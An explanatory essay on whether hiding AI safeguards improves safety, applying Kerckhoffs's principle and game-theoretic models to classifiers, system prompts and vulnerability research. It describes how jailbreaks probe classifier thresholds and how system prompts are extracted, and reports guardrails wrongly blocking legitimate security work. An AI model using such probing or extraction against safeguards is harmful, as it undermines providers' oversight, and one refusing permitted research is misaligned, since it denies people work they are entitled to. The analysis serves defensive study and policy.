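# What undisclosed AI safeguards can and cannot show about a system's safety

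## AI safeguards, their secrets and Kerckhoffs's principle

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as background instructions, filters and teams that look for abuse. The companies that run the most capable systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish a fair amount about these measures and keep the rest secret. A user may not know the wording of the instructions, the point at which a filter acts or, in some cases, that a filter has acted.

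Safeguards matter more as models become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections because of this.

The question of whether hiding such protections helps is much older than AI. Cryptographers hold that a design should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its owner can replace. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers. Security engineers call the opposite practice, relying on a hidden design, "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. The argument applies to AI safeguards only in some respects, and telling which ones requires some knowledge of the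 safeguards' parts.

### One request through a deployed system

A system prompt is text that a chatbot provider's software places before a user's question to steer the model's answers. Either the provider or the developer of the application writes it. System prompts are quick to change, so they are a convenient way to fix problems in a model's behavior. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with them, reports that the model had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt on the company's website largely fixed the problem, while a fix in training was left for later models.

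The question also passes through an input classifier. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes such a classifier as a model that only judges whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. The classifier produces a score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each covering a particular type of harm. Most are versions of its Claude models prompted or trained for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can then stop the answer entirely, or it can add instructions to the system prompt so that the main model responds differently, a technique the company calls response steering.

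A newer option is to pass the question to a weaker model, which is probably what would happen to the student. When Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) appeared in August, virology was still one of the subjects that triggered such a "fallback" from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. According to the post, staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating permitted content from safeguarded content, and train the classifier on data developed from those rules. They also include a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard treats as harmful) to release the model sooner. The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own testing.

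If the input classifier lets the question through, the model may still decline, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, along with further protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. If the model does answer, an output classifier scores the answer before the student reads it, since a request can look innocent until the answer reveals its purpose. A jailbreak is an input that defeats these layers and gets help the safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain.

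Account monitoring adds a slower layer to these safeguards. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries together, because some abuse, such as an automated influence operation, is visible only across many interactions. Anthropic can then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

The two versions of the June model show how much the outer layers matter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do. Fable 5 has additional classifiers and is open to the public. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at release only a small number of vetted partners could use it. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to the older model. Evidence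 about a model is therefore poor evidence about the system people use, and the outer layers that account for the difference are also the easiest parts to change, remove or hide.

### Four things a provider can hide

When a provider says it keeps the details of its safeguards confidential, it can mean several things. It may hide that a safeguard exists. It may disclose the safeguard but hide how it works, such as whether a separate model scores requests, what that model examines, and what happens after a high score. It may explain the mechanism but hide the exact parameters, such as the threshold or the wording of the rules. Or it may hide whether the safeguard acted on a given request.

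A provider can disclose that a safeguard exists and how it works without disclosing its parameters or when it is applied. Anthropic announced the biology classifier on Fable 5, described how it was built, and shows users when a fallback occurs. The August post illustrates the boundary between allowed and blocked content with a diagram but gives no numbers, so mostly the parameters remain secret. The existence and rough mechanism of response steering are also public, but an answer written under added instructions looks like any other unless the provider marks it, so a user who knows the policy may still not know whether it applied to a particular answer.

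The four secrets also affect different people. Attackers gain most from learning the mechanism and the parameters, which show where to direct an attack, while honest users lose most when the action is hidden. Our student, given a thin answer about viral entry, could not tell whether virologists know little about the subject, the model lacked the information, or a safeguard had changed the answer. Providers can quickly move a safeguard from one arrangement to another. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards, which was aimed at the development of rival frontier models, to an ordinary fallback within two days of release.

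Some safeguard components are fully public. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes openly licensed classifiers that judge content against a policy their operator supplies. An operator could publish everything about such a filter except the policy. This resembles the arrangement cryptographers recommend, in which the mechanism is public and only the key is secret, but whether the policy functions as a key depends on what properties a key must have.

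### The enemy knows the system

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs tried to explain why the French army's ciphers were bad. He first distinguished a few people exchanging letters for a while, who can use any number of ingenious tricks, from an army, which needs a method that will serve its commanders indefinitely. Those commanders cannot change their conventions whenever they please, and they must carry nothing that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch.

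He laid down six requirements for the army's problem. Three are about convenience. The system must suit the telegraph, be portable and need only one operator, and be easy to use. The other three are about security. The cipher must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Later writers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. The correspondents must also be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

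Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and he expressly excluded the key. He argued that even without corrupt clerks, a secret apparatus held by too many people could be compromised in any engagement in which one of them took part. An army would therefore have to restrict such a system to its commanders-in-chief, leaving most of the army without a cipher. He would have condemned the code dictionary that the army was using on this ground alone. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille, a pierced metal plate for scrambling the order of letters, because it depended on secrecy, although he thought it was the product of long and patient research.

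Kerckhoffs worried about misplaced confidence in ciphers as much as about leaks. He tells of a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war when the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while its cipher official was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it. The son deciphered the dispatch in a few hours. Kerckhoffs attributed the general faith in weak ciphers partly to the complete absence of serious work on how to break them.

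Sixty-six years later, the mathematician Claude Shannon turned the requirement into an assumption. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability. Choosing a key means choosing one transformation, Tᵢ, and applying it to a message M gives the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which i the sender picked. The protection therefore comes entirely from the enemy's uncertainty about which transformation the sender chose. A system with only one transformation has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can reverse that transformation.

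Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied, in part, that they can treat the choice of system as part of the unknown key. For example, a message might use substitution, transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches between several substitution alphabets). This approach gives a rough measure of how much uncertainty a hidden design adds. A choice among these three types adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, compared with about 88 bits for the key of a simple substitution cipher, which is one of 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet.

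This calculation is impossible for an entirely new design, because the enemy cannot assign it a probability. For that case, Shannon argued more simply that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the system to be found out eventually. He did not say how long that would take, which matters a good deal for a safeguard that a provider revises every few weeks.

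Computer security adopted the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it, under the name "open design", among eight design principles for protecting stored data. Levchenko (2017) reproduced the page for students in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. The principle is that protection should depend on the possession of specific keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and never on attackers' ignorance. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons: many reviewers can examine the mechanism without the review endangering it, skeptical users can check that the system is adequate for their purposes before relying on it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. The last reason applies unevenly to AI, because a classifier that runs only on the provider's machines is not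 distributed in their sense, even though millions of people may send it text and see what comes back.

### Why a key can be secret when a design cannot

All these writers allow one secret and distrust the others, so the difference has to lie in the properties of keys.

A key is hard to guess partly because there are many possible keys, but Shannon's analysis shows that a large number of keys is not enough. The simple substitution cipher has 26! keys, yet anyone who intercepts roughly 30 letters of English can break it, because the regularities of the language rule out all solutions but one. Shannon estimated the amount of text needed as about H(K)/D, where H(K) measures the size of the key space and D measures the redundancy of the language, or how predictable its text is. Security therefore depends on the size of the secret relative to how much the enemy can observe. A classifier's threshold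 is a single number, and every blocked or answered request gives some indication of where it lies. An attacker doesn't even need to know the threshold, only to find one harmful request that scores below it.

A key is also easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English reprint of Kerckhoffs's article, that people often forget this half of the doctrine. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but he warned against relying on anyone to do it amid the accidents of a long campaign. Design secrets are much harder to replace. To revise the Fable 5 biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, developed new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it again, which took several weeks. If the old rules had leaked, replacing them would presumably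 have taken similar work.

A leaked cipher key is easy to replace because, in a good cipher, one key works as well as another. Replacing a safeguard setting only because it has leaked makes the safeguard somewhat worse. A provider chooses a threshold because it gives the best available balance between missed harm and false positives, so any other value blocks more students or lets through more attackers. Similarly, a provider words a system prompt a certain way because that wording worked.

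Losing a key does not expose other systems. A stolen password opens one account, and the same login system is still secure with a different password. But all users share the system's design, so if one person works out how to fool a provider's classifier, the method is likely to work from every account until the provider repairs the classifier.

The passwords and credentials that decide who may log in to a less restricted AI model are true keys, but the filters in front of a public chatbot have nothing comparable. The student and a would-be poisoner both type ordinary sentences, and the student holds no secret that would tell them apart. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore hard to apply to AI, because it tells designers to put all the secrecy in the key, and a content filter may have no key. In Shannon's terms, such a filter is closer to the system with one transformation. Kerckhoffs's warning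 still applies, however, and a provider should not count on attackers staying ignorant.

### What the principle leaves open

Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system not need a secret design to be secure. People often shorten this to a rule that designs must be public, but a system can meet the requirement while its owner discloses nothing. The test is how much protection a safeguard would still give if everything about it except its keys were published. Secrecy is an extra if most of the protection would remain, but the safeguard depends on secrecy if little would.

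The misreading has some basis in the text. Kerckhoffs went on to urge the ministry to give up secret methods altogether and adopt only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone and neighboring countries could copy if they liked. He also thought that officers would stop making the blunders that reveal the key only after they had learned to break ciphers themselves. These are good arguments for publicity, but they are additional to the principle and concern an army that had to train thousands of people.

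Later authorities accept secrecy as a supplement. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* reproduces remarks by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who advised designers to assume that opponents know the system in detail. A former official of the US National Security Agency had told him that the agency routinely assumed serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. Once designers had assumed this, Bellovin saw "nothing wrong with trying to keep it secret", since secrecy gives opponents one more obstacle. His example was the German Enigma machine. British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors, which was a fixed feature of the design and not part of the key.

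Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They call the intuition that hiding a system helps protect it technically correct, because an attacker facing a well-built system of unknown design first has to discover the design. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it is risky and breeds false confidence, and they add that decades of experience have shown that opacity weakens systems indirectly. They do not ask for every detail to be disclosed. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar disagreement in a footnote. Almost everyone agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it, but some people used to military security would still hide the design to make breaking in harder and, especially, to increase the intruder's risk of detection. An AI provider that can suspend accounts can make a similar argument,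 because an attacker who must experiment leaves traces.

### Safe against whom, and how would anyone know

Claims of this kind need a threat model, a statement of which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop and what knowledge and resources they have. Shannon's assumption is part of a threat model. He defended it partly because it serves "to delineate sharply the opponent's knowledge", and he treated resources separately, considering in one part of the paper what an enemy with unlimited time and manpower could do and in another how much labor a solution takes. Hall and colleagues stress that a threat model also includes what a system does *not* protect against, which designers are less willing to write down.

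A threat model for an AI safeguard has to state at least who the attacker is, what the attacker knows about the classifiers and the system prompt, how many attempts and accounts are available, and whether success means one forbidden answer or a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defines threat models for high-risk domains and assesses its safeguards against them. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, and it concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a strong claim if the testers had read the classifier's rules beforehand, but a modest one if they were outsiders with a week and no information.

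Whether secrecy makes a system safer, by hindering attackers more than the defender, is a separate question from whether it leaves people outside the company any grounds to believe the system is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons for open design address both questions. Their doubt that secrets last concerns the system's safety, while their point about the skeptical user concerns what an outsider can establish. If a provider hides an excellent safeguard, the public is well protected but has only the provider's word for it. If it publishes a poor one, outsiders have good grounds for thinking it poor. A provider may also hide a poor safeguard and sincerely believe in it, as the French war ministry seems to have once believed in its cipher.

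## How secrecy changes who finds a flaw first

A hidden design slows down everyone who looks for flaws in it, including people who would report them. Secrecy therefore makes a system safer only if it slows attackers more than it slows the people who would report flaws. Security engineers long argued the point from experience, but there is little formal work on it. The two main formal analyses reach different answers, largely because one treats the amount of searching as fixed and the other makes it depend on who would choose to search.

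### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson made the earlier attempt in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He borrowed a theory that engineers use to predict how software becomes more dependable through testing. Suppose a flaw shows itself at an average rate of ε per hour of testing. The chance that it survives t hours is then e^(−εt), so the obvious flaws disappear early and the obscure ones linger. Anderson and two colleagues had shown that in a large program the number of flaws with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, where K reflects the initial quality of the code. Adding up the survivors gives the rate at which the next flaw appears:

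E ≈ ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will run for about another 10,000 hours before it fails again.

If the design is hidden, each flaw becomes λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature software, and this example uses λ = 5. The defenders' 10,000 hours now find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would with the design open, so more flaws remain. Someone with full access would find the next one in about 2,000 hours. The attacker lacks that access and works five times more slowly, so the two effects of secrecy cancel and the search again takes about 10,000 hours.

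The effects of secrecy on attackers and defenders cancel only if it slows both sides equally. A company could give its own staff full access for testing and hide the design from everyone else, and the attacker in this example would then need 50,000 hours. Anderson replied that a commercial product might have dozens of inside testers but tens of thousands of outside ones, whose combined effort would soon exceed the insiders' even if λ were 100. That reply is weaker for AI safeguards because it depends on outsiders reporting what they find, and a provider may do most of the useful testing itself, using staff and automated tools with access to the design. Such a provider could keep much of the fivefold advantage.

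In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson explained that the result assumes many similar, statistically independent flaws, which testers find at random and vendors fix immediately. He did not think real systems met these conditions, and he regarded the theorem mainly as a way to identify which departures from them matter.

Several factors favor openness. Vendors often leave known flaws alone. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems, on average, the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team gave one vendor a nine-month grace period, which it spent arguing about which department was to blame. The prospect of publicity puts pressure on such vendors. Programmers may also write more carefully when they know others will read their code, and users of open products may be more willing to report problems.

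Other departures favor a closed design. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can check open source code for it immediately, while an attacker facing a closed product has to build test cases. Volunteers also tend to fix whatever annoys them, so a hostile government may study a dull component of an open system far more closely than they do. And a closed product may attract more hostile testers, who are often much better at finding flaws than evaluators the vendor pays. Anderson thought that people might be more hostile to Windows than to open-source Linux, partly because an attack on Windows works on more computers. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

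Attackers have an advantage whether or not the design is open, because they need only one flaw. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spent a million hours would remove about 1,000 flaws, leaving a 99.9 percent chance that the attacker's flaw was still there. Jailbreaks may well resemble this case, since there are countless ways to phrase a harmful request.

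### When only the attacker thinks it worth the trouble

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models a game in which examiners choose their targets. A good examiner reports any flaw, and a bad one exploits or sells it. The bad examiner expects a larger reward, because an important flaw can sell for a great deal on the black market, while reporting it usually earns a modest bounty and some professional credit.

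The simplest version has two examiners and two systems, which are identical except that one is open and the other is closed. Each examiner searches one system or neither. Searching the open system is free, and searching the closed one costs k, which covers the extra labor and risk. Whoever finds a flaw first wins a reward V. An examiner who searches a system alone always wins, and if both search the same system, the more skilled one is more likely to win.

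Let p_open and p_closed be an examiner's chances of winning on each system. The open system is then worth V · p_open and the closed one V · p_closed − k. The examiner prefers the closed system when

V · (p_closed − p_open) > k

Suppose the reward is 10 for a bad examiner and 3 for a good one, and that k is 2. If an examiner expects one equally skilled rival on the open system and none on the closed one, choosing the closed system raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. That gain of 0.5 is worth 5 to the bad examiner, which is more than k, but only 1.5 to the good examiner, so only the bad examiner enters. The same happens for any gain between 0.2 and about 0.67.

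The gain depends on what the rival is likely to do. If one examiner in five is bad, and bad examiners choose the closed system while good ones choose the open system, an examiner would win 90 percent of the time on the closed system and 60 percent on the open one. The gain falls to 0.3, which is worth 3 to a bad examiner and 0.9 to a good one, so neither has a reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Only good examiners then find flaws in the open system, and only bad examiners find them in the closed one.

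Park and Park's Lemma 1 covers examiners of varying skill. If the bad examiner's reward is at least 2k, a winner on a closed system is strictly more likely to be bad than a winner on an open one. In the proof, the examiners cannot all choose the closed system, because either could move to the open one and win for certain at no cost. They also cannot all choose the open system, because the least skilled would win less than half the time there, and a bad one among them would do better alone on the closed system. There must therefore be some range of skill at which bad examiners choose the closed system and good ones do not.

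At k = 6 the lemma no longer applies, since 2k is 12 and the bad examiner's reward is only 10. With equal skill, a bad examiner expects 5 from sharing the open system and 4 from having the closed one alone. Both types stay on the open system, nobody examines the closed one, and secrecy has worked. (An unskilled attacker with less than a 40 percent chance on the open system would still choose the closed one.)

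This protection depends on the attacker having the open system as an alternative. Park and Park also consider examiners who can search as many systems as they like, so they decide whether each closed system is worth its cost on its own. A bad examiner alone on the closed system would make 10 − 6 = 4 and would enter, while a good one would lose 3 and stay out. In this example, a cost between 3 and 10 keeps out only the examiners who would have reported the flaw, and a cost above 10 keeps out everyone. Someone who wants a particular AI model to help with a weapon is in much the same position as the bad examiner, since a flaw in another company's filter may be of no use.

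### What changes with a crowd

The lemma compares systems in which someone has found a flaw, but a provider also cares how often flaws are found. Attackers may find a flaw first less often in a closed system, even if they make up a larger share of its first finders. Suppose examiners find a flaw in a closed system 10 percent of the time, and half of the first finders are attackers. Attackers then find a flaw first 5 percent of the time. If examiners always find a flaw in an open system, and a fifth of the first finders are attackers, that figure is 20 percent.

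Park and Park's Theorem 1 deals with this by adding more examiners. Their number is now random, the two systems can differ in value, and each examiner has a private level of motivation that multiplies the reward. A larger share of bad examiners than of good ones exceeds any given level of motivation. In every equilibrium, if someone wins, the winner is more likely to be good in an open system than in a closed one. If the expected number of examiners is large enough, a good examiner is also more likely to win the open system than the closed one when cases with no winner are counted. For a bad examiner to be more likely to win the closed system than the open one on the same basis, the density of good examiners at very high levels of motivation must also stay below a fixed fraction, less than one, of the density of bad ones.

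A flaw is unlikely to go undiscovered when many people examine a system. If a system attracts five examiners on average, the chance that it attracts none is e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent. Once someone almost always finds the flaw in both systems, which system is safer depends on what kind of person finds it first.

Theorem 2 extends the result to any finite number of systems with different values and costs. If at least one closed system attracts searchers, bad examiners' share of the value won across closed systems is larger than their share of the population, and their share across open systems is smaller. If there are also enough examiners and the same condition on high motivation holds, the overall comparisons from Theorem 1 hold between every open system and every closed one.

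Park and Park also estimated how many examiners are enough. The table gives upper bounds on that number for one open and one closed system of equal value. The bounds apply when a fifth of examiners are bad, bad examiners have an average reward of 2, and the most skilled examiner counts at most twice as heavily in the contest as the least skilled.

| Average reward of good examiners | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
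|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.9 | 31 | 54 | 222 |

These numbers are small for a popular product. They rise sharply when good and bad examiners want almost the same thing, and if the most skilled examiner counts five times as heavily, the last figure becomes 4,303. Park and Park did not go beyond k = 2 and consider higher values unrealistic, given how many people have examined proprietary software over the years. A provider that relies on secrecy is in effect claiming that its k is much higher.

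### How well AI safeguards fit the model

Many people try to jailbreak chatbots, but few of them can tell whether an answer about a pathogen would really help to make a weapon, and fewer still would spend weeks on a universal jailbreak for that one subject. The number of capable searchers for a given harm matters more than the size of the crowd, and it could be quite small. The "many eyes" argument for openness has the same weakness. Hall and colleagues trace the argument to a saying from open-source software, that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and they point to public contests in which the US standards agency NIST invites researchers to attack every candidate cipher. They also pass on a warning from the security writer Bruce Schneier that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix it promptly.

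How much a good examiner's discovery helps depends on the repair. Park and Park assume that good examiners report flaws to get them fixed, but otherwise leave out what happens after a discovery. A software patch usually removes the flaw, but a new classifier rule may block one phrasing and miss similar ones. Anthropic also took several weeks to revise the biology classifier on Fable 5. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's study of bug databases, which concluded that finding flaws reduces the number left very slowly. If jailbreaks are as plentiful, it matters little who finds a particular one. It matters more for universal jailbreaks, because one repair might block a whole method.

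The model also leaves out that attackers of a hosted AI system leave traces with the provider, unlike people who find flaws in ordinary software on their own computers. Because of these traces, attackers' discoveries can lead to repairs too, though perhaps only after some harm.

The assumption about effortless searching is more delicate. The theorems for larger crowds need some good examiners, however few, who can search open systems without effort. Park and Park have in mind people who find flaws by accident. The AI equivalent is users who receive a forbidden answer without trying to get one. If everyone must make even a small effort, the result for very large crowds may fail. Competition then leaves only the most motivated searchers in both open and closed systems, and the mix of good and bad searchers becomes similar in the two. Park and Park expect the open system to remain safer at realistic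 crowd sizes, but they have not proved it.

Even if a developer published a classifier's rules, a researcher who wanted to examine it would still need an account, time, some money for queries and permission to attack the system.

### A cost that only honest searchers pay

Park and Park treat a promise not to sue researchers as part of a system's openness. Anderson had already noted that a law against reporting defects can work much like tamper-proof hardware. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against the disclosure of flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had described as expert witnesses at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the injunction hearing, and readers downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

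AI companies usually set the legal terms through contracts. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* had earlier raised the same problem with six developers' terms, including Meta's and Midjourney's, which often ruled out independent research on vulnerabilities. According to Hall and colleagues, some AI researchers have also been told to redact parts of their findings.

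It is hard to measure how much such terms discourage people, but there is now better evidence than anecdote. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) studied 36 researchers in Britain and the United States and eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. A summary of the work, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), reports that participants mentioned contract law far more often than any anti-hacking statute. Some had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects, and one remarked that terms of service do not stop real adversaries.

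The participants had all experienced legal risk, so the study cannot show how common the effect is among researchers in general. The study is also not independent of the theory it supports, because Sunoo Park co-authored both, as well as the paper by Hall and colleagues.

Still, the participant's remark points to a gap in the model, which assigns the same k to good and bad examiners. With the earlier rewards of 10 and 3 and gain of 0.5, both types will examine the closed system if the technical work sets k at 1, because 5 and 1.5 both exceed 1. But if a legal risk adds 1 to k for the good examiner and the bad one ignores it, the provider drives the good examiner away without hiding anything, because 2 exceeds 1.5, while the attacker continues.

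Some of the researchers found flaws but didn't report them for fear of the consequences. Pisaniello and colleagues call this stockpiling. The model also leaves this out, since it assumes that good examiners report what they find. A stockpiled flaw stays unfixed and can be passed to someone else. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for a collection of unreported flaws. The researcher says they refused, but admitted to having thought about it.

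A provider can lower this cost by promising not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report privately. It can do this without revealing anything about its safeguards, including their thresholds and rules. Larger bounties would also help. In the original example, with k = 2, a good examiner would enter if the reward rose from 3 to more than 4.

### When searching becomes cheap

In 2026, AI systems that find software flaws have changed how much effort this work takes. Park and Park expect more people to search, because searching takes less skill. They also note that human developers cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the tools report them. A good examiner gains less satisfaction from a report that sits in a queue, and a bad one can turn a flaw into an attack with less effort. Both changes would widen the difference between the two examiners' rewards and strengthen Park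 and Park's result.

A fall in k, the cost of examining a system, could make a hidden system more or less dangerous. In the two-examiner example with a gain of 0.5, nobody examines a hidden system when the cost is 6. If automation cuts the cost to 2, only bad examiners enter, so the system becomes more dangerous. If it cuts the cost to 1, good examiners enter too, and the hidden system begins to resemble an open one. A provider whose secrets used to deter everyone may therefore be worse off for a while, and would do well to bring in good examiners before the cost falls to the range where only bad ones enter.

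Secrets that protect a system only by making people search are likely to lose their value soonest. In *Obscurity is the only security*, Wilkins defends hidden measures as a way to delay intruders and set off alarms, but one of his examples shows how little delay they may give. An administrator can move a server's remote login service from its usual port, a numbered channel, to a random one, so that an attacker has to send about 32,000 extra probes to find it. But by his figures, an attacker could already scan the whole internet on one port in ten minutes, so Wilkins concludes that moving the port stops only the least skilled. His better examples are tripwires, such as an alarm that goes off when anyone on a server runs a command that its real administrators have agreed never to use.

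An automated attacker testing a hosted AI safeguard can write thousands of variations on a request with almost no human labor. The attacker still has to pay for queries and risk losing the account, and a provider can keep both the price and the risk high even if everyone knows how the classifier works.

The cost of finding flaws may also fall unevenly, because the most capable flaw-finding models have safeguards that can stop honest researchers. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's cybersecurity guardrails blocked a request in April for help with new configuration options in git, a common tool for managing code. In November, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI had banned some people who used its coding agent to take apart software,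 including one studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental". Some affected researchers were moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines without a provider's filters.

Governments can have the same effect on a larger scale. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported in June that nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter opposing the US government's restriction of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which they argued would weaken the country's defenders. Some restriction may be justified if it keeps a dangerous capability from attackers. But attackers can use stolen accounts or open-weight models and ignore the terms of both, so k may fall faster for them than for people who follow the rules. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, introduced with its Opus 4.7 model, could narrow the difference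 for researchers who pass its checks.

### Two secret ciphers and a secret explanation

There are historical cases on both sides, but none is a proper test because, as Park and Park point out, nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. The known cases are also a biased sample, since secret designs that never failed, or failed unnoticed, attract little attention.

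TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s that police forces and emergency services use in many countries. Its standards body, ETSI, gave the encryption algorithms only to organizations that signed confidentiality agreements. Three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, extracted the algorithms from a radio and announced their results in 2023. One algorithm, TEA1, took an 80-bit key but reduced it internally to 32 bits, which left about four billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to search quickly. Secrecy had kept independent cryptographers from finding this weakness for more than 25 years. An intelligence service would have had good reason to put in the effort to look for it, and would not have announced what it found.

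Banks had a similar experience with the processors that protect PINs in cash machine networks. According to Anderson, these had been in use for about 20 years and had drawn little attention outside the payment industry, although some of the manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more because the flaws were related, and the technology became largely ineffective. A hidden AI safeguard could fail in the same way if its classifiers share a weakness.

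The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) seems at first to support secrecy. IBM designed this cipher in the 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES relies on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM published the tables but, at the request of the National Security Agency, did not disclose how it had chosen them. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that tracks how small differences between messages spread through a cipher, and found that DES resisted it remarkably well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM had known of the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. Publishing the criteria would have revealed the attack while other ciphers were still vulnerable to it.

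The designers of DES kept their good reasons for its design secret, but anyone could examine the cipher itself for free. That makes it an open system in Park and Park's sense, and outsiders attacked it for years before they learned how IBM had chosen the tables. Its most serious weakness, a 56-bit key, was also visible to outsiders. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in the 1970s that the key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

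## Secret system prompts

System prompts rarely stay secret for long once somebody tries to extract them, whereas the ciphers in TETRA radios stayed secret for more than 25 years. Researchers have recovered system prompts from most of the applications they have tested, just by exchanging messages with each one. Most leading AI companies still keep their chatbots' system prompts confidential.

### What a system prompt can do

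A system prompt can give a chatbot a role, rule out subjects or set which instructions take priority when they conflict. Several parties may contribute to it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's maker sets rules that nobody else can override, the application's developer adds more, and users' instructions come last. These parties often cannot see one another's instructions.

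A system prompt can make a model safer. Anthropic used one to fix how Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide, and Neumann and colleagues found studies in which prompts reduced unsafe answers or blocked many malicious requests. But the model bases its answer on both the prompt and the user's message, and some messages influence it more than the prompt does.

### Why it is a poor secret

A model must read its system prompt to follow it, so the program that talks to the public always has the secret in its input. A well-built login system avoids this problem with passwords, because it can check them while keeping only a scrambled version. Developers often add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the rest. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined why this so often fails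 by measuring attention, which is roughly the weight a model gives each part of its input. Early in an answer, the weight shifted from the protective sentence toward the user's request for the prompt.

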